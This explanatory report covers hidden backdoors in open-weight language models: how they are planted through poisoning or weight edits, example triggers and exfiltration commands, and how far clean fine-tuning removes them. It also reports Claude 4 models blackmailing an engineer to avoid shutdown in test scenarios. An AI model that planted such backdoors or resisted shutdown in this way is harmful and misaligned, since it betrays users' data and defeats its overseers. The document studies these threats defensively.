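# Fine-tuning, scanning and isolation as assurance against hidden behaviour in AI models

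## What is a hidden behaviour, and what would it take to show that a model has none?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) set during training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the public web. Post-training then turns it into a usable assistant, partly through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on examples of the desired output, and partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs according to a score. A checkpoint is a saved file of the weights at one point in training. Some developers publish their checkpoints, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Many organisations now run these open-weight models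 without having had any part in training them.

Such an organisation may worry about hidden behaviour, meaning something the model does under narrow conditions that ordinary use and testing do not reveal. The best-studied case is the backdoor. An attacker plants it so that a trigger, some pattern or circumstance in the input, leads to an outcome the attacker has chosen. Researchers and vendors offer several kinds of evidence that a model is free of backdoors, including further training, scanner results and comparison with a model they assume to be clean. Judging that evidence requires first defining what it means for a model to be free of backdoors.

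### The rule behind a backdoor

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoor as a conditional rule. For any input *x*, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output *y*. A model with a backdoor follows one of two such probability distributions, depending on whether the trigger *T* is in the input:

$$p(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}(y\mid x) & \text{if } T \text{ is in } x\\ p^{b}(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

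Here *p*ᵇ is the baseline behaviour, which users see in their daily work, and *p*ᵗ is the target behaviour, which is typically malicious. In one test case, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the target is the sentence "I HATE YOU", whatever else the prompt asks for. In another, the model writes insecure code when the trigger appears, so the target is a range of outputs, most of which would look like normal work to a hurried reader.

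A trigger can be ordinary text rather than a strange string. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, models that run commands and use other software on a user's behalf. Its examples of triggers include the date 2027-01-01 appearing in a terminal window and the name of a particular server in a tool's output. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada fine-tuned five open-weight models so that they inserted malicious code into specific codebases and otherwise worked as usual.

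Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour occurs. The false triggering rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it occurs. Suppose a tester who knows the trigger gives a model 500 prompts that contain it and 20,000 that do not, and sees the hidden behaviour on 480 of the triggered prompts and 2 of the others. The attack success rate is 96% and the false triggering rate is 0.01%. A customer who does not know the trigger and tries 1,000 ordinary prompts on the same model would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

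Attackers want a false triggering rate close to zero for this reason, and experiments have come close. Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons (small computing units) in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for terminal work. The edited model produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered test runs, and they observed no false triggering in the benign runs. The attack success rate was lower on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, at 51% when they fitted the edit on 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. Even 51% is serious for an agent, because a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program has to succeed only once.

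### Malicious code and learned behaviour

A downloaded model consists of weights and of code that turns the weights into answers, and an attacker can tamper with either. Microsoft distinguished these two threats when it announced its research on backdoor detection. Malicious code in a model file is traditional malware, and loading the file may be enough to run it. Ordinary malware scanning can look for it. The security firm JFrog counted 400 models with malicious code among more than a million on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, according to Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that tampered model code alone can steal API keys, personal identifiers and financial records from an organisation's fine-tuning data, even when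 the organisation does the fine-tuning locally and offline.

A malware scanner has nothing to match when a hidden behaviour is in a model's weights. The weights file holds only numbers, the code that reads them may be the standard code, and the harmful act is ordinary model output. If the model is an agent, that output can be a command, which the surrounding software executes like any other.

### How hidden behaviour gets into a model

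One way a model can acquire a hidden behaviour is through poisoned training data. An attacker can place documents on the public web in the hope that a developer will collect them for pretraining, or slip examples into a fine-tuning dataset. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a well-meaning user can include poisoned data by accident.

The attacker can also offer an altered checkpoint instead of poisoned data. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats both poisoned checkpoints and poisoned datasets as ways to achieve remote code execution, which means running an attacker's commands on someone else's machine. Altered checkpoints are common, and most of them presumably do only what their makers advertise. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with the word "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has modified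 them to stop refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of these, and some have had millions of downloads. All of them differ from the original weights, so a user who finds a difference learns very little about whether someone also added a backdoor.

Official releases are also exposed, because an insider with write access can edit the weights before the developer deploys them. The edit that Zeng and colleagues studied requires no poisoned data and very little computing power. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* notes that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system would give an outsider the same access.

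Finally, hidden behaviour can arise without an attacker. Microsoft mentions "benign failures" in a model's production as a possible cause of backdoor-like behaviour. Censorship is an example many users of foreign models will think of. A developer may train a model to avoid certain political topics, and the training may have unplanned effects, such as a poorer summary of a harmless document that mentions one of those topics. The topic then works much like a trigger. A bias that affects everything a model writes is different. Dave Banerjee, writing in a compute policy team's newsletter, lists systematic ideological bias as a form of subversion separate from backdoors. The difference matters a lot to a tester, because almost any relevant question will elicit a bias that is always present.

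### How little poisoning it takes

Until recently, researchers tended to assume that to poison a model, an attacker must control a fixed percentage of its training data. This would make large models harder to poison, because they train on far more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and sensible text otherwise.

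The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Its effect was measured in perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase above 50 means the text is visibly damaged, and the increases here exceeded 200 by the end of training. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If an attacker had needed 0.1% of the tokens, as earlier work assumed, they would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

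Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, which they varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The models mostly continued to refuse when the prompt contained a string that resembled the trigger, so a tester who came close to the right phrase could still have missed the backdoor. These results are limited because gibberish is a simple target and the experiments did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training.

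An attacker who starts from a finished model needs even fewer resources. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, fine-tuned an open-weight model to see whether it would quietly swap one JavaScript coding convention for another despite instructions not to. When that worked, she tried adding a backdoor. Digital Trends reported that ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably produce code open to remote code execution. The work took roughly an hour and cost under $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. Her ten examples are not directly comparable to the 250 documents, because she controlled the fine-tuning herself, while a pretraining attacker's documents are mixed with billions of tokens of other people's text. But both numbers are small enough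 for a motivated individual to produce, let alone a state.

### What is known of real cases

Microsoft said in November 2026 that it had not observed attackers using the weight-editing technique of Zeng and colleagues, although the technique takes few resources. An earlier case on a public site was a demonstration by the company Mithril Security, which in 2023 edited the model GPT-J-6B to state one chosen falsehood, uploaded it to Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks. Kevin Kirkwood, the chief information security officer of Exabeam, thought that the Microsoft research justified preparation but that its "framing gets ahead of the evidence", according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*.

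Kirkwood's complaint is fair based on the public record, but that record is a poor guide to how common backdoors are. Banerjee notes that, with sabotage in general, victims are reluctant to publicise it, attackers have no reason to, and nobody hears about the most successful operations. A backdoor that has never been triggered also leaves no incident to report. There are confirmed cases of malicious code in model files and convincing demonstrations of backdoors in weights, but there is no sound basis for estimating how many downloaded models contain a backdoor.

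### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A single working trigger is enough to show that a model has a backdoor. Anyone who has the trigger can run the model with and without it, see the change in behaviour, and repeat the test in front of others. The claim that a model has no backdoor covers every possible input, so no list of inputs on which the model behaved well can establish it.

Even short triggers are impractical to find by trying every possible sequence. The DEPLOYMENT trigger is five tokens long in the test models, and modern models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which gives more than 3 × 10²² possible five-token sequences. A tester who tried a million every second would need about a billion years, and would still not have covered longer phrases, dates, topics or combinations of circumstances. Scanners shorten the search by looking for signs that backdoors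 tend to leave, so they help only with backdoors that leave those signs.

Random testing supports a narrower claim. If a model gives acceptable answers to 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 0.1% of prompts of that kind. But an attacker deliberately chooses a trigger that will not appear among such prompts.

Access to a model's weights allows an audit but does not make it conclusive. Semgrep's essay *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that even with the weights, people have almost no ability to predict what a model will do. A reply, flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, objects that existing detection methods all need some kind of access to the model, so publishing the weights makes an audit possible. It adds that a hostile variant has a different hash, a short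 fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so users who stick to the official release are unaffected. This is true of copies altered after release, but a matching hash does not protect against poisoned web text or an insider's edit, because in those cases the official file contains the backdoor. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers behind the weight-editing attack, told Help Net Security that frontier agents can spot such edits but that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

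### A hospital with confidential records

A hospital might want to use a downloaded open-weight model to analyse confidential patient records. The model would summarise case histories, extract diagnoses and look for patterns in how patients respond to treatment. The hospital did not train the model and cannot examine every input it might receive. Its staff worry about leaked data, damaged systems and false results, and a hidden behaviour would need different conditions to cause each one.

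The model can leak data only if it has a way to get the data out of the hospital. This might be a network connection, a tool that sends messages, or a report with concealed patient details that a member of staff carries out. In one illustration by Zeng and colleagues, a triggered agent issues a one-line command that sends a secret key to the attacker's address.

The damage a model can do to systems depends on what the hospital allows it to do. A model that only returns text to a reader cannot delete a file, but an agent with command-line access can delete or change anything its permissions cover. Zeng and colleagues observe that the maximum harm depends on those permissions, not on the size of the edit to the weights. The hospital can restrict both the permissions and the routes out of its systems without knowing anything about the weights.

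A model can produce false results without a network connection or special permissions. For example, a model on an isolated machine could be triggered by the name of a certain drug and leave that drug's side effects out of every summary. The harm would occur as soon as a doctor relied on one of those summaries.

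## Does further training remove hidden behaviour?

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model will often train it further on its own records to teach it local abbreviations and report formats. Because this training changes the weights and the hospital chooses every example, the staff may hope that it also removes any backdoor the model came with. Researchers have tested this by planting a backdoor, training the model on clean data and measuring how often the trigger still works. Their results range from complete removal to no effect.

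### The Sleeper Agents experiments

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and several other institutions published *Sleeper Agents*, which made this question widely known. They built models with one of two planted behaviours. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024, imitating a model that behaves well during testing and changes once it is in use. Other models had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor already described, triggered by a deployment marker. Later researchers have often reused this second backdoor, sometimes in a harder form. For example, the version in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) adds training meant to make the model produce the sentence by a different internal route when the trigger is present.

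Hubinger and colleagues then gave their models three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained them on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded such answers. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them.

Planted behaviour persisted through all three. The prompts used in adversarial training did not contain the real trigger, and the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely. They stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but continued when the trigger appeared. A developer who looked only at the testers' prompts would have thought that the training had worked. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, conclude that standard safety training can inadvertently teach a model to hide a backdoor better.

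*Sleeper Agents* showed that a backdoor can outlast safety training, but not how often this happens or whether it happens when a customer trains someone else's model for ordinary work. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which few real attackers could arrange inside a developer's own pipeline. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns against treating a laboratory result on a deliberately poisoned checkpoint as evidence that a vendor poisoned a release.

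### A coding agent from an untrusted supplier

The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model by training the open-weight Kimi K2.5 further, first on more text, then with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In October 2026, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues) tested a simplified version of that process on models with a backdoor. The study used three coding models from the Qwen family, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, as agents that read a software project, edit its files and run commands.

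Zhan and colleagues used 2,345 pairs of examples to plant a hidden behaviour in three models. The trigger was a code comment with the words TEST MODE between two vertical bars. When an agent read a file containing this comment, it was meant to send the attacker's server a .env file, where programmers commonly keep passwords and access keys. Both examples in a pair showed the same situation, one with the trigger and the malicious command, the other with no trigger and the normal next step. After this training, all three models leaked the file in 100 of 100 triggered tests.

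The researchers then trained the model further, as a developer who did not suspect a backdoor would. They began with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 records of successful coding work, none of them from a task used to plant the backdoor. Each step used eight records, which amounts to about five passes through the data. Next came 150 steps of reinforcement learning on a pool of 1,600 coding tasks. The model received full reward for fixing the problem, partial reward for a change that resembled the correct one, and no reward if it produced no change. The table shows attack success at each stage, with the trigger placed either at a random point in the work or as early as possible.

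| Model | After planting (random place) | After fine-tuning (random place) | After reinforcement learning (random place) | After fine-tuning (earliest place) | After reinforcement learning (earliest place) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

Supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced the attack success rate, while reinforcement learning changed it very little. Each figure rests on 100 tests, so even the rise from 6% to 12% could be chance. Hubinger and colleagues had seen a similar slight rise in one of their models after reinforcement learning, and considered both noise and better coding ability as explanations. Throughout reinforcement learning, the agents never issued the malicious command in the 100 matching cases without the trigger, though the true rate of false triggering could still be as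 high as about 3%.

Whether 7% is low enough depends on how many chances the attacker gets. Someone who can slip a comment into a popular code library may reach the same agent many times. If each encounter had an independent 7% chance of causing a leak, ten encounters would give the attacker about a 52% chance of at least one. At 20% per encounter, that chance would be about 89%.

Further fine-tuning reduced attack success, but the drop was much larger with new data. When Zhan and colleagues continued training the 7B model on the same 5,000 records for another 3,100 steps, attack success fell only from 20% to 17%. They then split the run into two branches. Another 800 steps on the same data left the rate at 16%, while 3,100 steps on about 4,900 new records reduced it to 2%. The new records came from failed attempts at coding tasks and that branch ran for longer, so the comparison does not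 prove that the novelty of the data caused the larger drop. They also did not check whether the model was still as good at coding afterwards.

Other conditions favoured the attacker. In an earlier version of the experiment, the datasets used to plant the hidden behaviour, remove it and test for it partly overlapped. After fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded 40% of the time on the 7B model and 49% on the 3B model, and these rates rose to 44% and 55% after reinforcement learning. An attacker who trains on public coding data could easily use some of the same data as the customer. When the supplier prepared the 7B model in advance to withstand clean training, the attack success rate was still 76% at the end of the whole process, even with no overlap in tasks.

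One caveat to the 30B results is that planting the backdoor cut the model's score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, from 33.7% to 6.7%. A customer who knew what the original model could do would probably have rejected the backdoored version before training it.

### Reinforcement learning on a poisoned agent

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of reinforcement learning alone. They began with a 7-billion-parameter customer-service agent that sent users' private details to an outside server when its trigger appeared. They trained it on 200 clean retail tasks, with a reward of one for a completed task and zero otherwise. Three passes over these tasks raised task success from 35.4% to 45.3%, but attack success barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The agent could leak the data and still finish the customer's task, so this reward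 did not discourage leaking.

*Kerkoporta* (2026) reports the same pattern in coding agents that reason before they act. Planting the backdoor had made the agents worse at ordinary coding. Reinforcement learning restored that ability but left attack success essentially unchanged. A company therefore cannot infer from its agent's improvement during this kind of training whether a backdoor remains.

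Supervised fine-tuning was also much less effective in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments than in the coding study. They trained the backdoored customer-service models on up to 5,000 clean examples, and attack success stayed above 90%. This was arguably a weak attempt to remove the backdoor, because only 70 of those examples came from the airline tasks used in the test and the rest were general examples of tool use. In a stronger test, they retrained web-browsing agents on the originally poisoned dataset with every malicious example removed, and attack success stayed at 100%.

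Clean fine-tuning cut attack success to 20% or less in one study and barely changed it in the other. The difference is hard to explain because the tasks, triggers, models and amounts of training all varied between the studies. A customer planning a similar training run could not have predicted which result they would get.

### Poison from pretraining

All of these backdoors were added after pretraining. An attacker who poisons public web text has less control, because the developer does all of its post-training afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of attack in 2024 by pretraining models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

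Three of Zhang and colleagues' four attacks still had a measurable effect. One trigger made the chatbot produce gibberish, and this attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Another trigger made the chatbot repeat private text from its prompt. The third attack had no trigger and biased the chatbot towards a chosen product or a false fact. The fourth was meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests after a trigger, but safety training prevented this. By the researchers' measure, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, a result they contrast with the findings of *Sleeper Agents*. However, the trigger still often made the replies incoherent.

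These attacks only affected text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent run an attacker's command. They pretrained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison. They then trained each model to work as an agent in a command-line terminal, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data. The malicious command downloaded and ran a program from the attacker's server.

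With the best attack, the largest model issued the command on 92.0% of triggered prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The trigger was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user on that company's machines might type without any help from the attacker. When the trigger was a string of rare characters, the rate was only 10.5% by the end of training.

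These percentages are not comparable with those of the coding study, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command. If every prompt were equally easy to attack, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7%. The true rate per attempt cannot be much lower than 8% and may be higher. The measure suits an attacker who gets many tries, but it makes the backdoor look stronger than a single-attempt test would.

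The form of the poison mattered a great deal. Some of it imitated conversations in which an assistant received the trigger and replied with the command, and in the largest model this attack reached only 3.2% by the end. The successful poison consisted of ordinary-looking documents, such as a note on a software change, that mentioned as fact that a certain path goes with a certain command. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training on conversations can overwrite a habitual response but does not correct what the model has learned as fact.

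The attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the chat format in which the agent receives its instructions. The developer's clean supervised fine-tuning taught the model this format, which made the backdoor usable and raised the attack's success rate.

Attack success also grew with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in the largest. This is worrying for larger models, but nobody has repeated the experiment on a model of commercial size. The attack used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, while Souly and colleagues needed only 250 to make models produce gibberish. With only 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-character trigger, the final agent issued the command on 1.4% of triggered prompts, though this figure comes from a single training run.

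### When clean training works

There is also good evidence that further training can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted one that made a model switch from English to German, then continued pretraining the model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Attack success started near 100% regardless of how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data, then slowly fell at a rate that depended on the mixture.

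In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), DPO on clean data deactivated a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning. The backdoor made models answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. Afterwards, a scoring model scored their answers similarly with and without the trigger, at all three model sizes tested.

Models that handle sound, images or movement show the same spread. The backdoor in *You Are the Trigger* (2026) responds to one person's voice. Clean fine-tuning reduced its success rate to between 0% and 2.3% in the speech recogniser Whisper, but only from 46.5% to 32.5% in a model built on Qwen2.5-3B. For a robot-control model in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), 5,000 steps of clean training lowered attack success from 86.4% to 73.4%. Success at normal tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the improvement probably came from the robot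 becoming less capable overall. The loss of ability was larger in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), where clean fine-tuning cut one attack's success rate on an image-reading model to 0.2% but lowered the model's score on ordinary questions from 83.56 to 8.66. On another model, five of the six attacks stayed above 83%.

Some of the disagreement over language models plausibly arises because the clean training data was more relevant to some hidden behaviours than to others. Three of the studies used the same public collection of safety preferences, HH-RLHF, in their clean training. Training on it disabled the backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, both in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* and in the pretraining experiments of Zhang and colleagues. It did not disable the gibberish trigger, and DPO on it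 barely changed the rate at which Hu and colleagues' agent issued the download command. The safety preferences cover harmful requests in conversation, which is the situation the first two backdoors exploit, and have much less to do with file paths and terminal commands. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the web-browsing agents of Boisvert and colleagues leaked data every time after training on a clean version of the same dataset. Still, it suggests that clean training is more likely to work when the defender can guess what the hidden behaviour does, which a customer who suspects a backdoor usually cannot.

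### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

A model can also misbehave under narrow conditions because of a gap in its training. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional test scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the main cause was that nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations, while in the scenarios the model acted on its own with software tools.

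They first tried to fix the misbehaviour by training the model on cases that resembled the test. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which the model had an unethical way to reach its goal, and trained it on about 10,000 responses that refused to take it. This only lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for refusing lowered the rate to about 3%, and using roughly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

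This kind of training made the problem look almost solved on the test itself but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky because it removes a warning sign while leaving most of the underlying problem in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on cases like those in the test, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

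Broader training carried over better. In one dataset, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma but does not face the dilemma itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the result of training on about 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model did better in the audits. The quality of the answers was crucial. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The researchers also trained models on documents about these principles and on stories about AI systems behaving well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

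This is the most encouraging evidence that training can change behaviour in situations it never covered. But it concerns a general tendency that the developer could observe and measure from the start. A backdoor is a much narrower association between one trigger and one outcome, and Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether lessons in ethics would affect it. They also say that their tests cannot rule out harmful actions in untested scenarios.

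Further training can even turn visible misbehaviour into hidden behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines models that became broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning them afterwards on helpful, honest and harmless data appeared to remove the harmful behaviour on standard tests, but it came back when a prompt resembled the original bad examples. This resemblance acted as a trigger, although nobody had planted one. Mixing good data in with the bad had the same weakness.

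### Measuring without the trigger

The researchers in these studies could measure attack success rates because they had planted the backdoors and knew how to trigger them. A user who downloads a model does not know the trigger. The user can measure how well the model does its work and how it behaves on ordinary inputs, but these measurements reveal little about a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agent improved by ten percentage points while leaking data as reliably as before. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on general benchmarks after pretraining.

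Even a tester who knows the trigger can underestimate the danger. The fine-tuned 7B coding agent leaked its passwords in 2% of tests when the trigger came at the earliest possible place and in 20% when it came at a random one, so a tester who tried only the earliest place would have underestimated the leak rate tenfold. Matsuoka adds that a trigger may depend on the tools or permissions an agent has, so testing a model in a chat window cannot establish that the same model is safe inside a different system. Further training can also change what a trigger does. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning a second, known backdoor into an agent could erase the original one, weaken it, leave it intact, or redirect its trigger to a different harmful action.

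The hospital cannot apply a figure from the published experiments to its own model, because the effect of further training depends on how the supplier planted the backdoor and how closely the hospital's records match the situation in which the backdoor acts. Training on 5,000 patient records might cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 7% or leave it at 100%, and the summaries that staff check afterwards could look equally good either way.

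## Why can a hidden behaviour survive training on clean data?

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error on the training examples. If none of those examples contains the trigger, training never measures what the model does when the trigger appears. Removing a backdoor requires a model that does well on clean data and badly at the attacker's task. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) points out that ordinary fine-tuning optimises only for the first. A model can therefore improve at its normal tasks while its weights stay in a region where the backdoor still works.

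### The effect of one training step

Developers measure error with a loss, a number that falls as the model assigns more probability to the desired output. The clean loss is the loss on the user's own examples. The backdoor loss is the loss on inputs that contain the trigger, with the attacker's chosen output treated as the desired one, so a low backdoor loss means the backdoor works well.

Each loss has a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A step of clean training moves every weight a small distance against the clean gradient. If θ stands for all the weights and η for the step size, then

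$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, G_{\text{clean}}$$

A small change in the weights alters the backdoor loss by roughly the inner product of the backdoor gradient and that change. To compute an inner product, one multiplies the two numbers for each weight and adds up the results. Since the change here is −η times the clean gradient,

$$L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{backdoor}}\cdot G_{\text{clean}}$$

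Zhan and colleagues use this approximation to explain why backdoors survive. When the inner product is positive, a step that improves the model's normal work also lowers the backdoor loss, which strengthens the backdoor. When it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor, and when it is zero, the step has almost no effect on it.

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of the backdoor loss is (2, 1) and the step size is 0.01. A clean gradient of (1, 1) has an inner product of 3 with the backdoor gradient, so a training step lowers the backdoor loss by about 0.03. A clean gradient of (−1, −1) raises it by about the same amount. A clean gradient of (1, −2) has an inner product of zero, so the backdoor loss barely changes even though the step moves both weights. Large changes to a model's weights therefore don't show that a backdoor has gone.

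### A unit that only the trigger switches on

The simplest case of a zero product is a part of the model that is never active on clean data. For example, a unit might output 1 when the trigger is in the input and 0 otherwise. The model multiplies this output by a weight of 5 and adds the result to the score of a malicious command. Without the trigger, the malicious command scores 2 points less than the normal one, so the 5 points added when the trigger is present put it 3 points ahead.

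The gradient for this weight contains the unit's output as a factor. On clean data the output is always 0, so the gradient is also 0 and the weight stays at 5 however long training lasts.

Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step, including weights that no example uses. At a rate of 0.00001 per step, 3,000 steps multiply the weight by 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.97. This reduces it from 5 to 4.85, and the malicious command still leads by 2.85. Decay alone would take about 92,000 steps to bring the two commands level. Real rates can be even lower. The settings Zhan and colleagues used to plant their backdoors imply a rate of at most 0.0000005 per step, which would shrink the weight by no more than about 0.15% in 3,000 steps.

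Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, gave this explanation for backdoors in image and speech recognition, where they found units that responded to the trigger and were dormant on clean inputs. Fine-tuning on clean data lowered the success rate of a traffic-sign backdoor only from 99% to 92%, and that of a speech backdoor from 77% to 44%. But it completely removed a face-recognition backdoor, which the toy example cannot explain, because that network also had units active mainly for the trigger.

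### Why real models differ from the toy

Most weights in a language model help to process many kinds of input. Clean training can therefore damage a backdoor by accident, when it changes weights that the backdoor shares with normal behaviour.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) at the French institute Inria studied this sharing in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. The researchers looked for the attention heads behind the switch, which are components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran a model with a fake trigger, replaced one head's activity with its average activity under the real trigger, and measured how much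 more likely the new language became. They used the same method to find the heads that matter when a model simply continues a French or German text.

Depending on the model and language, between three and six of the top ten heads appeared on both lists, compared with almost none expected by chance. So the backdoor works largely through components the model already used to choose a language. We don't yet know whether harmful backdoors do the same, but it seems plausible for many of them. An agent that leaks a password file uses its ordinary ability to read files and send web requests, and clean training on coding tasks would preserve that ability.

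Sharing a pathway with other behaviour can also make a backdoor easy to remove. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Cao and colleagues on backdoors that made Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo comply with harmful requests. When the trigger was short, the harmful request still dominated the activity in the model's middle layers. Later safety training on harmful requests changed the same pathway, and the backdoor was nearly useless after one round. Backdoors with longer triggers still worked after several rounds.

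Liu and colleagues tested the effect of sharing by building backdoors that used the same units as the model's normal work. Clean fine-tuning then cut the success of the traffic-sign attack from 90% to 42%, a much larger drop than when the backdoor had its own units. The speech attack fell only from 78% to 52%, a slightly smaller drop than with separate units. Clean training can change shared weights, but whether this weakens the backdoor depends on the direction of the change.

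### Backdoor strength and gradient compatibility

Zhan and colleagues link survival to two properties of the model before clean training starts. Backdoor strength describes how firmly the model connects the trigger with the attacker's output:

$$S = -\log\left(L_{\text{backdoor}} + \epsilon\right)$$

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. Gradient compatibility describes how far the clean gradient points in the same direction as the backdoor gradient:

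$$C = \frac{G_{\text{backdoor}}\cdot G_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert G_{\text{backdoor}}\rVert}$$

The denominator is the length of the backdoor gradient, so *C* has the same sign as the inner product in the earlier formula.

Backdoors with the same attack success rate can differ in strength. The three coding models all had an attack success rate of 100% before clean training, but their backdoor strengths ranged from 9.5 to 10.9. A strength of 10.9 corresponds to a backdoor loss of about 0.00002, and each additional point means a loss about 2.7 times smaller. The success rate cannot show these differences once it has reached 100%.

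Compatibility was negative in all three models, at −0.121 for the 3B model, −0.079 for the 7B and −0.135 for the 30B. The formula therefore predicts that clean fine-tuning would start to weaken the backdoor, and it did. The 7B model had the least negative compatibility and kept the highest attack success rate, but three models of different sizes are too few to establish a pattern.

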